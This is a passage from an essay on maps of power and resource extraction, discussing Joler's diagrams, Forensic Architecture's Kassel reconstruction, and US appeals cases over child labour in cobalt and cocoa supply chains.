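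Vertical Atlas, the publication for which Joler made New Extractivism, makes the related criticism that maps fail to capture lived realities. It points to the many people who build their own infrastructure or find other ways to organise. For example, a line from the springs of Maconí to the city would show the water leaving, but not the people who walked for five days to protest about it.

Mapmakers have two good replies. Crawford argues that people need a map of power before they can challenge it. Bruder's examples suggest that some resistance works only while the employer doesn't know about it, so nobody should publish a diagram of which workers are fooling which sensors. But neither reply explains leaving out strikes, contracts and court cases that are already public. Content moderators and data labellers who publish accounts of their own jobs have shown that workers can choose what to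 reveal.

### In what sense is a map forensic?

Joler's biography for Biennale Warszawa says his Facebook study included "deep forensic investigations". The word "forensic" invites comparison with Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London founded by the architect Eyal Weizman. The group reconstructs particular incidents, such as a bombing or a police shooting, from videos, photographs, building plans and witnesses' accounts. Lawyers and campaigners can take these reconstructions to courts and public inquiries. Weizman and the media theorist Matthew Fuller call this approach investigative aesthetics, because it uses models, images and sound to establish facts.

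One of the group's best-known cases is the murder of Halit Yozgat, whom neo-Nazis shot in his family's internet café in the German city of Kassel in 2006. An intelligence officer had been in the café at about that time but said he hadn't noticed the killing. Forensic Architecture built a full-size copy of the rooms, tested what someone in his position could have seen, heard and smelled, and concluded that his account was not credible. The officer's defenders could dispute the timing or the loudness of the shots, and if they were right, the conclusion would fail.

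"Forensic" comes from the Latin for "of the forum", where Romans argued their cases. SHARE Lab's work is often forensic in the everyday sense of examining technical traces, as in its study of Hacking Team's email headers.

The Facebook map as a whole is not forensic in the older sense, because a lawyer couldn't use it to prove that Facebook turned a particular photo into a particular advertising category. Joler has called it more symbolic than accurate. Some of its parts would be much better evidence. A dated screenshot showing that advertisers could select people by "ethnic affinity" documents a specific act by Facebook, which could challenge it only by showing that the screenshot was false or misleading. New Extractivism has no such parts, but it doesn't need them because Joler presents it as allegory.

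The courtroom standard is hard to apply to large systems. Forensic Architecture could test the officer's story because it concerned a few minutes in a few small rooms. Nobody could reconstruct the world's cobalt trade in that way, and anyone who waited for such proof could say little about why children work in mines at all. In the Kunstkritikk interview, Toscano distinguishes subjects that somebody has hidden, where he places Forensic Architecture's, from systems that are hard to represent even when nobody hides them. A claim about a system can still be tested one link at a time.

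### From a miner's pay to Apple's profit

American courts have had to decide what one such link means. In *Doe 1 v. Apple Inc* (2024), Judge Neomi Rao describes John Doe 1, a boy from the Congo who left school at nine to pick up ore. At 15 he was carrying heavy bags of rock for Kamoto Copper Company (KCC), for 10 to 15 cents a trip, when he fell nearly 20 feet into a tunnel. The fall broke his back and left him paralysed.

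He and 15 other miners or their representatives sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla. According to their complaint, KCC supplied cobalt to Glencore, the company that controlled it. Glencore sold the cobalt to Umicore, which refined it and sold it to Apple. On a diagram this would be five names and four lines:

John Doe 1 → KCC → Glencore → Umicore → Apple

The case never reached a trial, so nobody has proved these links. The court assumed they were true. It held that the chain was enough to give the miners standing, the right to have a court hear their claim for damages, but not enough for the claim to succeed. The miners were relying on a law against knowingly benefiting from "participation in a venture" that uses forced labour, and the court held that buying cobalt through a global supply chain isn't participation in a venture. As Rao explains, the companies owned no part of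 their suppliers and didn't share the suppliers' profits and risks.

A line on a diagram also doesn't show whether the boy worked freely. The complaint alleges that hunger drove children to the mines, that "sponsors" lent them food and money and took repayment from their earnings, and that some miners were told they would never work in the region again if they stopped. A lower court had ruled that this wasn't enough to allege forced labour. The appeals court decided the case on the question of the venture.

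In July 2025 the same appeals court dealt with *Coubaly v. Cargill Incorporated*. FindLaw's text of the case describes eight people from Mali who said traffickers had forced them to work as children on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire. They sued seven importers, including Nestlé and Hershey. Judge Justin Walker compared their case with the Apple case in a pair of diagrams in an appendix. In the Apple case, he wrote, "a direct line" ran from the companies through their suppliers to the miners, whereas in the cocoa case nothing specific joined the farms to the importers.

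The Malians pointed out that the seven importers bought about 70 per cent of the country's cocoa. The court didn't accept this as a substitute for the missing link. Suppose each farm sold all its cocoa to one buyer, and had a 70 per cent chance of selling to one of the seven. The eight plaintiffs had worked on seven farms, so the chance that at least one of these farms supplied an importer would be over 99.9 per cent, but the chance that all of them did would be about 8 per cent. The figure also wouldn't show which importer had bought from which farm. A market share can therefore support a diagram of the whole industry without establishing what a particular company owes a particular person.

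Walker accepted that the miners hadn't traced the particular cobalt they dug, and that the cocoa workers wouldn't have to trace particular beans. A link to the seller would have been enough for the court. Walker also admitted that his Apple diagram was simplified, because some suppliers sold only to certain companies.

Even a complete chain to Apple wouldn't establish a claim about power. A stronger claim would be that, in a given year, Apple could have ended child labour at KCC's site by threatening to buy elsewhere, and that it profited from not doing so. Someone who wanted to defend this claim would have to add at least six things to the diagram:

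| What to add | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Route: Umicore used KCC's cobalt in what it sold Apple that year | Purchase records that show other sources |
| Work: children worked for KCC and couldn't freely leave | Evidence that they sold ore independently and had no debts |
| Knowledge: Apple knew, or should have known | Competent inspections that found no children |
| Size: Apple bought enough for its threat to matter | Records showing that it took a tiny share of KCC's output |
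| Cause: KCC would have changed its practices | A similar threat that only made KCC switch buyers |
| Profit: Apple paid less because of the children's low pay | Proof that it paid the same for cobalt from well-run mines |

The court found it "purely speculative" that an order against the technology companies would help the miners. According to The Fiji Times' *US court sides with Apple, Tesla, other tech companies over child labor*, Rao also wrote that the miners hadn't shown that the companies had the power to stop child labour. But the boycott of eastern Congo's tin and tantalum suggests that electronics companies have a lot of power when they act together. It also suggests that withdrawing is a dangerous way to use that power, so the miners' claim would need evidence that KCC would have kept the mine open and hired adults.

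Profit may be the hardest item to establish. The companies called themselves buyers of a "fungible metal", meaning one batch of cobalt is as good as another. If Apple paid the normal world price, the money saved by paying a boy 15 cents a trip may have stayed with KCC, Glencore or a local trader. But cheap labour at many mines could still have lowered the world price, which would have slightly benefited every buyer, including those that never bought from KCC.

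The amount of money per phone would be small in any case. If a phone contains 8 grams of cobalt and cobalt costs $30 a kilogram, the cobalt in each phone is worth 24 cents. A company that sells 200 million phones a year would spend $48 million on cobalt, and underpaying miners could account for only part of that. So Apple's profits can't depend much on the boy's low pay, and Apple could easily afford to pay more for cobalt from a mine that employs adults safely.
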